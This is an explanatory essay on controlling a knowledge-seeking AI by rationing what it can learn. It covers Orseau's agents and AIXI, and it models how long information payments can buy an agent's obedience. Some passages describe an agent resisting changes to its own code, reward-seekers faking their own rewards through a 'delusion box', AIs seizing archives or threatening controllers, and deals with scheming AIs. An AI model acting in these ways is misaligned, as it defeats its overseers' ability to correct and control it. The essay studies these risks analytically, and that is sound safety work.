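# Controlling a knowledge-seeking AI by rationing what it can learn

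## What the proposal is and what it needs

Rationing information is a proposed way to steer an AI that values learning. The people who control what it can learn can bargain with it by offering or withholding information. The idea applies most directly to a knowledge-seeking agent, whose only goal is to learn about its environment. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced a mathematical version of such an agent, which needs no teacher to set tasks or give rewards. An agent with other goals is harder to steer this way because the offer of information competes with those goals.

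An agent "wants" information here if it picks its actions according to how much it expects to learn from them. The argument doesn't depend on whether it feels anything like curiosity.

### A source or a wage

People could use the agent's desire for knowledge in two ways. One is to be worth learning from, as informants. An informant who dies can teach the agent nothing more, one who stops talking teaches it less, and one who lies may leave it with a less accurate picture of the world than it had. So an agent that values humans as a source of knowledge has a reason to keep them alive, talking and truthful, but no reason to obey them. Nobody gives it orders, and it works out for itself how to treat its informants to gain the most knowledge.

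The other way is to reward the agent with observations. A controller, the person or group that tries to steer the agent and decides what it may observe, withholds something the agent wants to see and releases it after the agent complies. For example, a controller with a thousand unpublished measurements might release ten for each day the agent stays inside its permitted network. In principle, the controller can use these rewards to make the agent obey on any matter. But they give the agent no particular reason to look after people who have no information it wants.

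Neither form is an established method, and both appear only as scattered suggestions, often made in passing. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe, but its closing table does not include payment in information. The nearest entry is "easily satiable goals", an idea credited to Shulman, in which the AI would get close to its maximum reward just for continuing to receive a signal that humans could cut if they suspected misbehaviour. While preparing the survey, Sotala posted *Wanted: "The AIs will need humans" arguments* on the forum LessWrong, asking readers for arguments that an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying humanity. He described his own section on the subject as "pretty empty". One reader came close to the first form of the proposal by suggesting that superintelligent systems would study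 human history to work out what kinds of aliens they might one day meet. Another remarked that storing detailed scans of humanity would take few resources, which suggests that an AI could keep the information without keeping humans alive.

Later suggestions are also improvised. A commenter on *Curiosity as a solution to AGI alignment*, another LessWrong post, reasoned that an AI bent on learning quickly would tend to spare living things because they are hard to predict, but conceded that it might also be curious about what happens when it pokes them. Elon Musk's hope for a "maximally curious" AI is similar, and Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* replies that scientists' interest in fruit flies is rarely good for the flies. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends that humans use their specifically human abilities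 to "amaze" AI and so win its cooperation. People now also discuss paying AI systems to cooperate, but the rewards mentioned in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* are money and computing power, not knowledge.

### What an observation is worth

A wage needs a unit. The usual one comes from a simple model of learning that Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a website of interactive demonstrations, sets out step by step. An agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, together with a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent does not know what sort of environment it is in. It therefore keeps a set of hypotheses, each a full account of how the environment responds to actions, and gives each one a probability. The probabilities it starts with are its prior. After every observation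 it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a hypothesis = old probability × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (overall chance of the observation)

Hypotheses that predicted the observation well gain probability at the expense of the rest. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent uses these updated beliefs to collect as much reward as it can. To get a knowledge-seeking agent, Aslanides replaces the reward with the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs and leaves the rest of the design unchanged.

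Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For probabilities p it equals −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. Information gain, also in bits, measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose a controller knows which of eight boxes holds an object, and the agent considers all eight equally likely. The agent's entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The agent asks whether the object is in one of boxes 1 to 4, and the controller truthfully answers yes. Four boxes remain, so the entropy falls to log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and the agent has gained 1 bit of information. Repeating the answer adds no information, because it leaves the same four boxes. Truthful answers to two more questions that each split the remaining boxes evenly reveal the object's location, after which the controller has no more information about it to offer.

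Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, use the game of 20 Questions to make the same point. A good player tries to split the remaining possibilities, so the best question depends on what the player has already asked. Their agents never ask a question twice, because the answers do not change and the agents remember them. A question that splits the possibilities unevenly yields less information on average than one that splits them evenly. "Is it in box 1?" has a one-in-eight chance of identifying the right box and a seven-in-eight chance of eliminating only one box. Its average gain is about 0.54 bits.

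The biggest difference between information and other incentives is that information runs out. A controller who uses reward can send the same number every day, and it counts in full each time, which Shulman's scheme depends on. A controller who uses information has a limited supply, and its value depends on what the agent already believes. Suppose an agent starts out 93% sure of box 1 and gives each other box 1%. Its entropy is about 0.56 bits, so the complete answer is worth on average less than a fifth of the 3 bits it was worth to the first agent, even though the controller knows just as much in both cases.

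Learning something can make an agent more uncertain, which complicates the definition. If the second agent learns that the object is *not* in box 1, its entropy rises from 0.56 to 2.8 bits, because the other seven boxes are now equally likely. The information it gains is about 3.8 bits when measured as a shift in belief, but negative when measured as a fall in entropy. The two measures agree on average over the possible answers, and an agent has only that average to go on when deciding what to ask or what to pay.

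An observation can be unpredictable without being informative. If the controller flips a coin behind a screen and reports the result, the agent could not have predicted the report, but it learns nothing about how its environment works. Orseau and colleagues show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that an agent built to seek information gain does not count such noise as information, so a controller cannot reward it with coin flips once the controller has no real information left to offer.

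### Wanting information for itself, or for something else

Almost any agent with almost any goal has some use for information. A delivery robot, for example, needs to know which roads are closed. Information that an agent wants because it helps with some other goal is called instrumental information. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) ties the demand for it to Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning the average score its goals give to the possible outcomes. This is because such an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists knowledge and control of the environment, including humans, among the goals an AI might adopt as a means to its real ones.

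The theorem covers only free information, so it does not show that every capable AI will work for information. Suppose that, in the eight-box example, boxes 1 to 4 are in one room and boxes 5 to 8 are in another. An agent whose only task is to lock the room with the object in it will give something up for the first bit, which identifies the room. It will give up nothing for the other two bits, which identify the box, because they cannot change which door it locks. A knowledge-seeking agent that knows the room still has 2 bits to gain and would give something up for each. A controller therefore runs out of information to offer as a reward sooner with an instrumental learner, at the point where further answers stop affecting the agent's decisions.

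A controller can't tell whether an AI values knowledge for its own sake just by watching it investigate things. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* compares curiosity with the survival instinct. An effective AI has to survive to get anything done, and it can act on that without any instinct to survive. If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes how an AI might seek knowledge in a similar way. It could look back over cases in which odd discoveries later proved useful and adopt a deliberate policy of seeking out more of them, "passionlessly". Such an AI would accept some facts it had no present use for in exchange for its work, which makes it easier to bargain with than the agent locking doors. But it would give up no more for those facts than it expected to gain from them. An AI that reads everything in sight may therefore still refuse to work in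 exchange for things to read.

Designers can also train an AI to seek information both for its own sake and for use in a task. Bachman and colleagues trained neural networks on tasks such as judging whether the person in a photograph is wearing a hat, while letting the network see only one small block of pixels at a time. The network earned one reward for the task and another for each look that improved its prediction of the whole picture. It received the second reward whether or not the information helped with the task. The designers added that reward to improve performance on the task, and performance did improve. How such an agent would respond to a controller depends on the relative size of the two rewards.

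### Three conditions

Leverage is the largest sacrifice the agent will make for the controller in return for information. A wage gives the controller leverage only if three things are true, and people who hope to survive as a source of knowledge depend on the same three:

1. The agent wants the information more than what it gives up for it.
2. The controller holds information that the agent cannot get elsewhere.
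3. The agent cannot simply take it.

The cases that follow test these conditions in very different settings, from mathematically defined agents to thirsty monkeys and unpaid apprentices.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, even for an agent that values only knowledge. Doing the controller's chores takes time away from exploring, so the agent compares the bits on offer with the bits it would forgo. The condition is even harder to meet when humans are the source of knowledge, because they take up land and energy that an AI could put into telescopes. Humans would have to be more interesting to the agent than the next best thing it could study with the same resources.

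The second condition concerns the withheld stock, which is what the controller knows and the agent neither knows nor can find out elsewhere. If the agent can lift the lids of the eight boxes itself, the controller can offer it at most a small saving in effort. The agent's outside option is what it could get from now on by refusing to comply, and this tends to improve as the agent becomes more capable. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives an obvious route, adding cameras and other sensors or sharpening existing ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a different kind of dependence with the same weak point. In that model, humans restore AI systems after failures and prefer to restore the aligned ones. This can give aligned systems an evolutionary advantage, but only while AI systems still depend on people for repairs.

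A designer can try to build the monopoly into the agent itself. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) describes an "oblivious agent" with a partly hidden goal that it can learn about only through outside feedback. Information here is the opposite of a wage, because the agent does what people intend so that they won't step in and tell it what it did wrong. The design shows that a monopoly on one narrow topic, the agent's own purpose, can at least be specified. A monopoly on knowledge of the world at large would be much harder to arrange.

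The third condition is about force and theft. Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to ask when a powerful, acquisitive AI would refrain from plundering humanity. One of his answers is that people can withhold what they have not yet produced, so an AI with no long-term stake in humans would do better to trade on credit than to steal. Applied to information, this means that the results of future experiments are safer from theft than an archive, which an AI could take all at once by breaking in. This protection lasts only as long as people can refuse to run the experiments, and a strong enough AI might use threats to stop them from refusing.

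In *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny and colleagues expect that AIs powerful enough to take over probably would not want a deal with humans. They aim their offers at AIs that conspire against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of winning. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly think that control by reward keeps an AI safe only as long as humans can stop it from getting the reward by other means.

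Rationing information does, however, guard against forgery better than rationing reward. An agent that works for a reward signal may learn to forge the signal, but a knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing new from an observation it wrote itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets them alter their own inputs, and finds that it undermines three types of agent, including the reward-seeker, while the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as expected. To cheat its controller, the knowledge-seeking agent would have to get at the genuine observations, so the controller still has to guard those.

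## Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which wants only to learn

Laurent Orseau designed the knowledge-seeking agent as an alternative to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reward-maximiser. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about its environment, and initially gives shorter programs more probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to work out what an agent with a given goal would do if its intelligence had no limits.

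Orseau objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it depends on a "teacher", who sets its tasks by deciding what to reward. In the 2014 journal version, he added that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

AIXI can also stop exploring too soon, because it values information only for the reward it may bring. Aslanides shows an extreme case in which a small variant of AIXI is placed in a maze. The agent starts out believing that the squares next to it are very probably traps, where it would lose 5 points a step forever. It loses only 1 point a step by waiting in the corner, so it stays there for the whole run. The maze has no traps, but the agent could learn that only by moving.

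Orseau's remedy was to remove the reward. He places his agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI is based on. Solomonoff induction weighs up programs to predict a stream of data, but it takes no actions. The knowledge-seeking agent also acts, but only to learn. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau says that for this agent "exploration is exploitation", so it never faces the choice a reward-seeker must keep making between using what it knows and looking for something better.

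### Two ways to score an observation

AIXI and the knowledge-seeking agents all rate a plan with the same formula:

V = E[γ₁u₁ + γ₂u₂ + γ₃u₃ + …]

V is the value of the plan. Each u is the utility of one future step, meaning the score the agent gets from it. Each γ (gamma) is a weight, usually smaller for later steps, that keeps the sum finite. E stands for the average over all the futures the agent considers possible, with likelier futures counting for more. To judge how likely an observation is, the agent combines the predictions of all its hypotheses:

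ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

Here e is an observation and ν (nu) is a hypothesis. The agent currently gives that hypothesis the probability w(ν), and ν(e) is the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true. The total, ξ(e) (xi), is the "overall chance of the observation" in Bayes' rule.

The agents differ only in u. For AIXI, u is the reward. For the entropy-seeking agent of 2011, it is the surprise of the observation:

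u = −log₂ ξ(e)

An observation the agent gave a one-in-two chance scores 1 bit, and one it gave a one-in-sixteen chance scores 4 bits. The expected score is the entropy of the agent's next observation. Orseau also defined a "square" variant, u = −ξ(e), which likewise favours unlikely observations but has a maximum score.

For the information-seeking agent that Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2013, u is the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

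u = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

Ent is entropy, and w now stands for the agent's whole set of probabilities. The technical name of this agent, KL-KSA, comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average score of an action works out as:

E[u] = Σ w(ν) × KL(ν‖ξ), where KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) × log₂(ν(e) ÷ ξ(e))

The second sum, over the possible observations, measures how far one hypothesis's predictions diverge from the agent's combined prediction. If all the hypotheses agree on what an action will produce, every divergence is zero and the action is worth nothing, even if its result is unpredictable. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) instead scores the shift in belief, and credits the idea to Storck and colleagues (1995) as well as to Orseau's group.

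Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a lever and considers them equally likely. If the first is true, pulling the lever lights a red lamp 90% of the time and a green lamp 10% of the time. If the second is true, the percentages are reversed. A screen beside the lever shows one of 16 patterns of static at random, whichever hypothesis is true.

The overall chance of a red lamp is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the chance of a green lamp is also 0.5. The entropy-seeker therefore expects 1 bit from pulling the lever. If the lamp is red, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, and the entropy of the agent's beliefs falls from 1 bit to 0.47. A green lamp lowers the entropy by the same amount, so the information-seeker expects 0.53 bits. The other 0.47 bits that the entropy-seeker expects are noise, since even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not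 be sure which lamp would light.

Each pattern has a one-in-sixteen chance of appearing on the screen, so the entropy-seeker expects 4 bits from watching it. But after any pattern, the probability of the first hypothesis is still 0.5 × (1/16) ÷ (1/16) = 0.5, so the information-seeker expects 0 bits.

| Action | Entropy-seeker's expected score (bits) | Information-seeker's expected score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
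| Pull the lever | 1 | 0.53 |
| Watch the static | 4 | 0 |
| Pull a lever that never misfires | 1 | 1 |

The entropy-seeker keeps watching the screen because the static never becomes more predictable. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau concedes that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. The information-seeker pulls the lever instead. It expects to gain only 0.21 bits from a second pull, and at most 1 bit in total, however many times it pulls.

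The last row of the table shows why the 2011 design looked sound. If the lever never misfires, the two agents give it the same score, because the agent's own ignorance is then the only source of surprise. Orseau's 2011 theorem concerns deterministic environments, in which the same actions always have the same results. He proved that, for certain ways of weighting the future, the agent in such an environment eventually does as well, by its own measure, as if it had known the environment from the start.

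### What the theorems promise

The 2013 theorems cover environments with randomness, as long as a program could describe the probabilities. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee. It learns how much reward its own behaviour will bring, but it can stay wrong about the alternatives forever. For example, the agent in the corner correctly predicted how much reward it would lose by waiting, but it was wrong about the squares next to it.

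The formula shows why the information-seeker does better. Opening a door has a positive expected gain for as long as two plausible hypotheses disagree about what lies behind it. The agent may still end up with more than one hypothesis. Aslanides's example is the theory that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which nobody can refute before then.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent that only wanted to predict its future correctly might prefer a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, because its predictions there would be perfect. Orseau raises this case in the MIRI interview and says that a knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to entering such a trap, because it would learn nothing new inside and would give up everything it could have learned outside.

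Reward-seekers have more trouble with traps than the information-seeker does. According to Aslanides, in an uncertain environment with traps, a reward-seeker that is sure to find the best rewards eventually must explore so boldly that it falls into them. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes a reward-seeker that explores more safely and aims only to approach a mentor's performance. The information-seeker judges actions by its own beliefs, so it can avoid only traps it has some reason to suspect.

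All these results describe ideal agents. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how far both kinds of knowledge-seeker are from anything a computer could run. If the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, a program can approach near-optimal behaviour by repeatedly revising its answer, but nobody can tell whether it has run for long enough.

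### The agents in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested simplified versions of these agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent starts in a corner and can sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile hides a dispenser that gives the agent 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step it spends there. Before every move, the agent simulates 600 possible futures, each six steps long. The knowledge-seekers' score is the share of reachable tiles they visit, averaged over 50 runs.

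The experimenters tried two sets of hypotheses. With the narrow set, the agent knows the layout of the maze and is unsure only where the dispenser is. With the broad set, it is unsure about every tile separately. Aslanides gives the results after 200 steps in the thesis behind the paper:

| Agent | Tiles visited, narrow set | Tiles visited, broad set |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeker | 77.2% (± 20.6) | 98.8% (± 0.9) |
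| Entropy-seeker, square variant | 66.2% (± 27.4) | 86.9% (± 7.8) |
| Entropy-seeker | 65.9% (± 29.6) | 72.7% (± 10.0) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations. With the narrow set, the runs vary so much that the information-seeker's lead means little. Part of the lead is also accidental, because once that agent has found the dispenser, it has nothing left to learn. Every action is then worth zero to it, so it moves at random and covers some new ground. The entropy-seekers stay on the dispenser because its irregular payouts are the only unpredictable thing left in the maze.

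With the broad set, the information-seeker can still learn something from every unvisited tile, so it covers almost the whole maze. Its lead over the ordinary entropy-seeker is partly due to a technical problem. The planning method needs to know the highest possible score, but surprise has no upper limit, so the programmers had to make one up.

Aslanides also put a tile that emits random signals next to the starting position. Both entropy-seekers stopped there and watched it, while the information-seeker explored the maze as usual.

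In an example run from the paper by Aslanides and colleagues, the information-seeker soon comes across the dispenser, ignores its 100-point reward and continues exploring. By step 440 it has discovered more than 90% of the maze and is still learning a little from tiles it has already visited.

With the narrow set, both entropy-seekers collected more reward than the agent whose only purpose was to collect reward. Aslanides expected the reward-seeker to do at least as well as any other agent with the same hypotheses. He considered a bug in the planning code but thought that implausible, and he left the result unexplained. This is a reason to be a little careful with these experiments.

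### The delusion box

An intelligent agent will probably be able to interfere with its own cameras and sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Orseau represent this with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program that turns what the world sends into what the agent sees. At first, the program changes nothing.

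A reward-seeker will set the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step, even before it is certain that the box exists. If it gives the box's existence a probability of P, and could earn an average reward of r honestly, then trying the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes that a world without a box would give the full reward. Trying the box is therefore better once P is greater than 1 ÷ (2 − r). For example, if the agent could earn 0.5 per step honestly, it will turn to the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

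Aslanides built a version of this into the maze, with a tile that lets the agent rewrite its own rewards. A reward-seeking agent searches for the dispenser until the tile comes within its six-step planning range, then goes straight to the tile. After that, every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. The one that seeks a goal would show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success, and the one that tries to predict its observations would feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

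The knowledge-seeker in their argument is a form of the 2011 agent. Its utility is −ρ(h), where h is its history of actions and observations and ρ(h) (rho) is the combined prior probability of all the programs that could have produced that history, so the agent gains by ruling programs out. Suppose that programs containing a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 0.2, and that the true program, which is one of them, has a prior probability of 0.001. Any of the programs with a box could have produced whatever the agent shows itself through it, so using the box can't bring ρ(h) below 0.2. Real observations can rule out the false programs and bring ρ(h) down towards 0.001, so the agent does better by observing the real world.

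In the MIRI interview, Orseau suspects that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake achieving. He grants that the 2011 agent's addiction to static could count as self-delusion.

Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. For the knowledge-seeker, they claim only that an agent that already knows which program is true will not use the box consistently. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

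In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) remarks that the arguments about the three agents that do use the box look formal but are not complete proofs. The argument about the reward-seeker, for example, assumes that exploring can make the agent almost certain that the box exists. Hibbard also points out that the knowledge-seeker's utility function and its way of weighting the future are both very specialised. It cares only about how much it will know at one moment, a fixed number of steps ahead, so the result may not carry over to an agent that also wants other things.

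To protect agents with ordinary goals from self-deception, Hibbard proposes that they score the state of the world, as described by their learned model, rather than their raw observations. He uses his dogs as an example: he is confident they are resting in the kitchen although he cannot see or hear them, and he cares about their welfare, so a comforting picture of them would not satisfy him. His argument rests on two worked examples, and his method requires designers to know something about the environment in advance. If he is right, knowledge is not the only goal that can protect an agent from self-deception.

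### What is left to control it with

Whoever controls AIXI's rewards can set its tasks. Rewards can't control a knowledge-seeking agent in this way, because to it a reward is just one more observation. The controller can still offer or refuse the agent access to observations.

A controller could reward the entropy-seeker with free, unlimited static, but would have nothing to withhold, because the agent could get static from any detuned television. The information-seeker wants real information, which a controller may well be the only one to have. But once that agent has nothing left to learn, no offer can influence it, just as the dispenser could not influence the agent wandering through the maze.

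Designers have some influence over the agent before it starts because they choose its hypotheses and prior. In the maze, the same information-seeker visited 77% of the tiles with one set of hypotheses and 99% with another. Designers can also make an agent with other goals seek information. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a reward-seeker that Tor Lattimore extended with a knowledge-seeking component. It switches to seeking information whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. A controller could use information to motivate such an agent only by offering more than that amount, unless the information also helped it earn reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* also draws on the 2013 agent for its design of a reward-seeker.

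A controller could also threaten to alter the agent's code. In the second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. The knowledge-seeker then has to prevent modification to keep choosing its actions intelligently, and the danger makes it somewhat more timid. It does not come to want only survival, because it learns nothing by staying intact. Still, a controller who relies on this threat gives the agent a reason to prevent the controller from accessing its code.

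Neither agent's formula contains a term for people. The theorem about traps does little to protect people, because an inescapable trap is one that ends the agent's own learning, and an agent that kills an informant can still learn from other sources.

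## Paying such an agent in observations: a worked example

A simple model can quantify how much obedience an information-seeking agent would give in exchange for real information. The model is an illustration made for this text, and its round numbers are not fitted to a real system.

The controller withholds a stock of observations containing K bits, measured by the agent's uncertainty about them. In each period, such as a day, the agent either obeys or explores on its own. If it explores, it expects to learn c bits. If it obeys, it learns only what the controller shows it at the end of the period. The agent cares only about the total number of bits it gains over its life, and it trusts the controller to show it what was promised. It will therefore obey as long as it gets at least c bits for each period it obeys.

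With K = 1,000 and c = 5, the controller can keep the agent working for at most 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 periods. In general, the limit is K/c periods, and changing when the agent receives its observations doesn't raise it. The agent would accept seeing nothing for 199 periods and everything at the end of the 200th, but it would not work a 201st period for the same stock. An agent that discounts the future, so that later bits count for less, would reject this delayed schedule even for 200 periods, because it would be giving up early bits for late ones.

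Another assumption of the model is that the agent's life is long but limited, so any time it spends obeying is permanently lost to exploration. An agent with endless time and no discounting could always explore later. It would lose nothing by obeying, and a single bit could be enough to get it to obey for any finite period.

### Why the payments cannot exceed the stock

The limit rests on the chain rule for information. The information in a series of observations is what the first one provides, plus what the second adds for someone who has already seen the first, and so on:

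I(S; O₁, O₂, …, Oₙ) = I(S; O₁) + I(S; O₂ | O₁) + … + I(S; Oₙ | O₁, …, Oₙ₋₁) ≤ K

S is the content of the stock, and each O is one payment. I stands for the expected information gain about S, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the stock consists of two files, each worth 600 bits on its own, with 200 bits in common. The first file the controller releases is worth 600 bits and the second 400, so the total is 1,000 bits in either order.

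*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines information gain as a fall in entropy, or uncertainty. Under this definition, the agent's total gain is its initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty, because the intermediate terms cancel when successive gains are added. The total therefore can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty.

The rule applies to what the agent expects to gain, because the agent uses that expectation to decide whether to obey. Its actual gain may be larger or smaller. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, measure gains as shifts in belief and find that these add up only in expectation. In their simulation, an agent estimated the probabilities of three outcomes from 1,000 samples. The sum of the individual shifts rose steadily, but the distance between the agent's current and original beliefs rose and fell, because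 some samples moved its beliefs back towards where they started. *Consistency tests in cosmology using relative entropy* (2018) reports the same contrast for a series of scientific measurements.

Averaged over all the worlds the agent considers possible, the gains it expects from successive observations add up to no more than the entropy of its prior. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) shows that in one particular world they can add up to much more. For a suitably chosen set of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with 10 bits of uncertainty, but in one world its expected gains total more than 33 bits.

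Suppose the controller opens the eight boxes from earlier one at a time, starting with box 1. Before each opening, the agent expects to gain some information: 0.54 bits when eight boxes are left, 0.59 when seven are left, and 1 bit when two are left. If the object is in box 8, the controller makes seven openings and the expected gains add up to 5.2 bits, although the agent started with only 3 bits of uncertainty. If the object is in box 1, the agent learns everything at the first opening, so the total is 0.54 bits. Averaged over the eight possible locations, the total is exactly 3 bits.

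A dishonest controller could exploit this. Suppose the controller offers, for each period of obedience, a 1-in-100 chance of seeing the whole 1,000-bit stock. The chance is worth 10 bits, twice the 5 bits the agent gives up by obeying. The agent would win an honest lottery after 100 periods on average, but the controller could rig the draw so that it never wins. An agent that initially gave cheating a probability of 1% would need 458 losing draws before it thought cheating more likely than not and stopped obeying. By then the controller would have had more than twice the 200 periods of obedience it could get by honestly giving the agent 5 bits per period, and would still have the whole stock, though the trick would probably work only once.

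### When the agent gets better at learning

The figure of 200 periods assumes that the agent never gets better at exploring. If improved sensors and methods instead double c every ten periods, keeping the agent obedient takes 5 bits a period for the first ten periods, 10 for the next ten, then 20, and so on. The first 40 periods use 50 + 100 + 200 + 400 = 750 bits. The remaining 250 bits cover three more periods at 80 bits each, so obedience ends after 43 periods.

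If the agent can also infer half of the stock from other sources, the controller has only 500 bits to offer. The first 30 periods use 350, and the remaining 150 are enough for three more periods at 40 bits each, making 33 periods in all.

| Stock (bits) | Periods of obedience if c stays at 5 | Periods of obedience if c doubles every ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 43 |
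| 2,000 | 400 | 52 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 62 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 142 |

When each period takes the same number of bits, doubling the stock doubles the time it lasts. When the number of bits per period doubles every ten periods, doubling the stock adds only about ten more periods, because each block of ten takes slightly more bits than all the earlier blocks combined. For example, the first four blocks take 750 bits in total, and the fifth takes 800.

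Slowing the agent's improvement would be more useful than doubling the stock. If c doubled every 20 periods instead of every ten, the original 1,000 bits would last 67 periods, whereas 2,000 bits would last 52 at the original rate. But the controller would need some other way to slow the agent down, since an agent that wants to learn has an incentive to get better at learning.

The amount of information the agent gives up by obeying could also fall, because its own exploration has diminishing returns. Sun and colleagues give the example of learning how biased a coin is by flipping it. The expected total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips. If the agent initially considers every bias equally likely, the first flip is worth about 0.28 bits and the hundredth about 0.007. An agent with only such a coin to study would soon lose very little by obeying. If c started at 5 and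 halved every ten periods, the agent would give up 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 bits in total, even if it obeyed forever. The controller's 1,000 bits would more than make up for that loss.

So leverage shrinks as the agent learns if the agent gets better at finding new things to learn faster than it uses up the old ones. That seems likely for a capable agent with access to the outside world. An agent confined to a small, familiar environment is easier to control by rationing observations, but then much of the control comes from the confinement.

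### Refilling the stock

Random strings would be the easiest way to replenish the agent's supply of observations, since a controller can generate a million coin flips with almost no computation. But the information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues places no value on them because they are noise.

A designer could get round this by giving the agent hypotheses about the strings. The location of the object in the eight boxes counts as information, even if chance decided it, because each of the agent's hypotheses specifies a box. If the hypotheses also specified the contents of a random file in the controller's safe, those contents would count as information too. This would make the initial stock larger but would not refill it later. A file of a billion bits would last 200 million periods at a constant rate of 5 bits per period. If the rate doubled every ten periods, the file would last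 241 periods.

An entropy-seeking agent values noise, but it can find its own and may even be able to make it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in a maze with a television that changes channel at random when the agent acts. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one the agent controls with a remote.

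Hou and colleagues' own design comes closer to the information-seeker. It rewards the agent for improving its predictions rather than for getting them wrong. One network predicts what the agent will see next, and a second estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. Static gives no reward in the long run, because no update makes it easier to predict. Many other methods need a lot of data before they can tell noise from something learnable, so a controller might be able to reward a real learning system with noise for a while.

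New discoveries refill the stock if the agent could not have made them itself. Suppose people discover r bits per period that the agent doesn't know. If r is at least c, the controller can reward the agent with new discoveries alone, and obedience can continue indefinitely. If r is smaller, the stock shrinks by c − r bits per period and lasts K/(c − r) periods. With r = 4 and c fixed at 5, the 1,000 bits last 1,000 periods instead of 200.

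The same discoveries help much less when the number of bits needed each period to keep the agent obedient doubles every ten periods. Four new bits per period then extend obedience from 43 periods to 45. Even 40 new bits per period, eight times the number needed at the start, extend it only to 60. To keep up, human research would also have to double its output every ten periods, from 5 bits per period at the start to 5,120 after 100 periods.

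A supply that grows this fast is mathematically possible. Sun and colleagues construct an environment in which ever richer sources of information become available so quickly that the agent's expected gain is infinite, even though it discounts the future. Human laboratories are unlikely to supply information that quickly, and an agent that learned faster than people would make a growing share of their discoveries first.

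New human behaviour refills the stock in the same way, since no archive contains what people will do next year. It too must add at least c bits per period, and the agent must be unable to observe it without the controller's help.

Puzzles are a harder case. These are problems the agent could solve from what it already knows, such as proving an unsolved theorem or running a long simulation. To an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, the solution contains no information. Real systems have limited computing power, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that computation can create information for such an observer. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. By traditional measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training method both have short descriptions.

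A real agent may therefore accept a solution as payment, but the solution only saves it time. If the agent could solve the puzzle in three periods, it would give up at most three periods of exploration for the answer, however long the answer was. Once it could solve the puzzle in one period, it would obey for at most one period in exchange for the answer.

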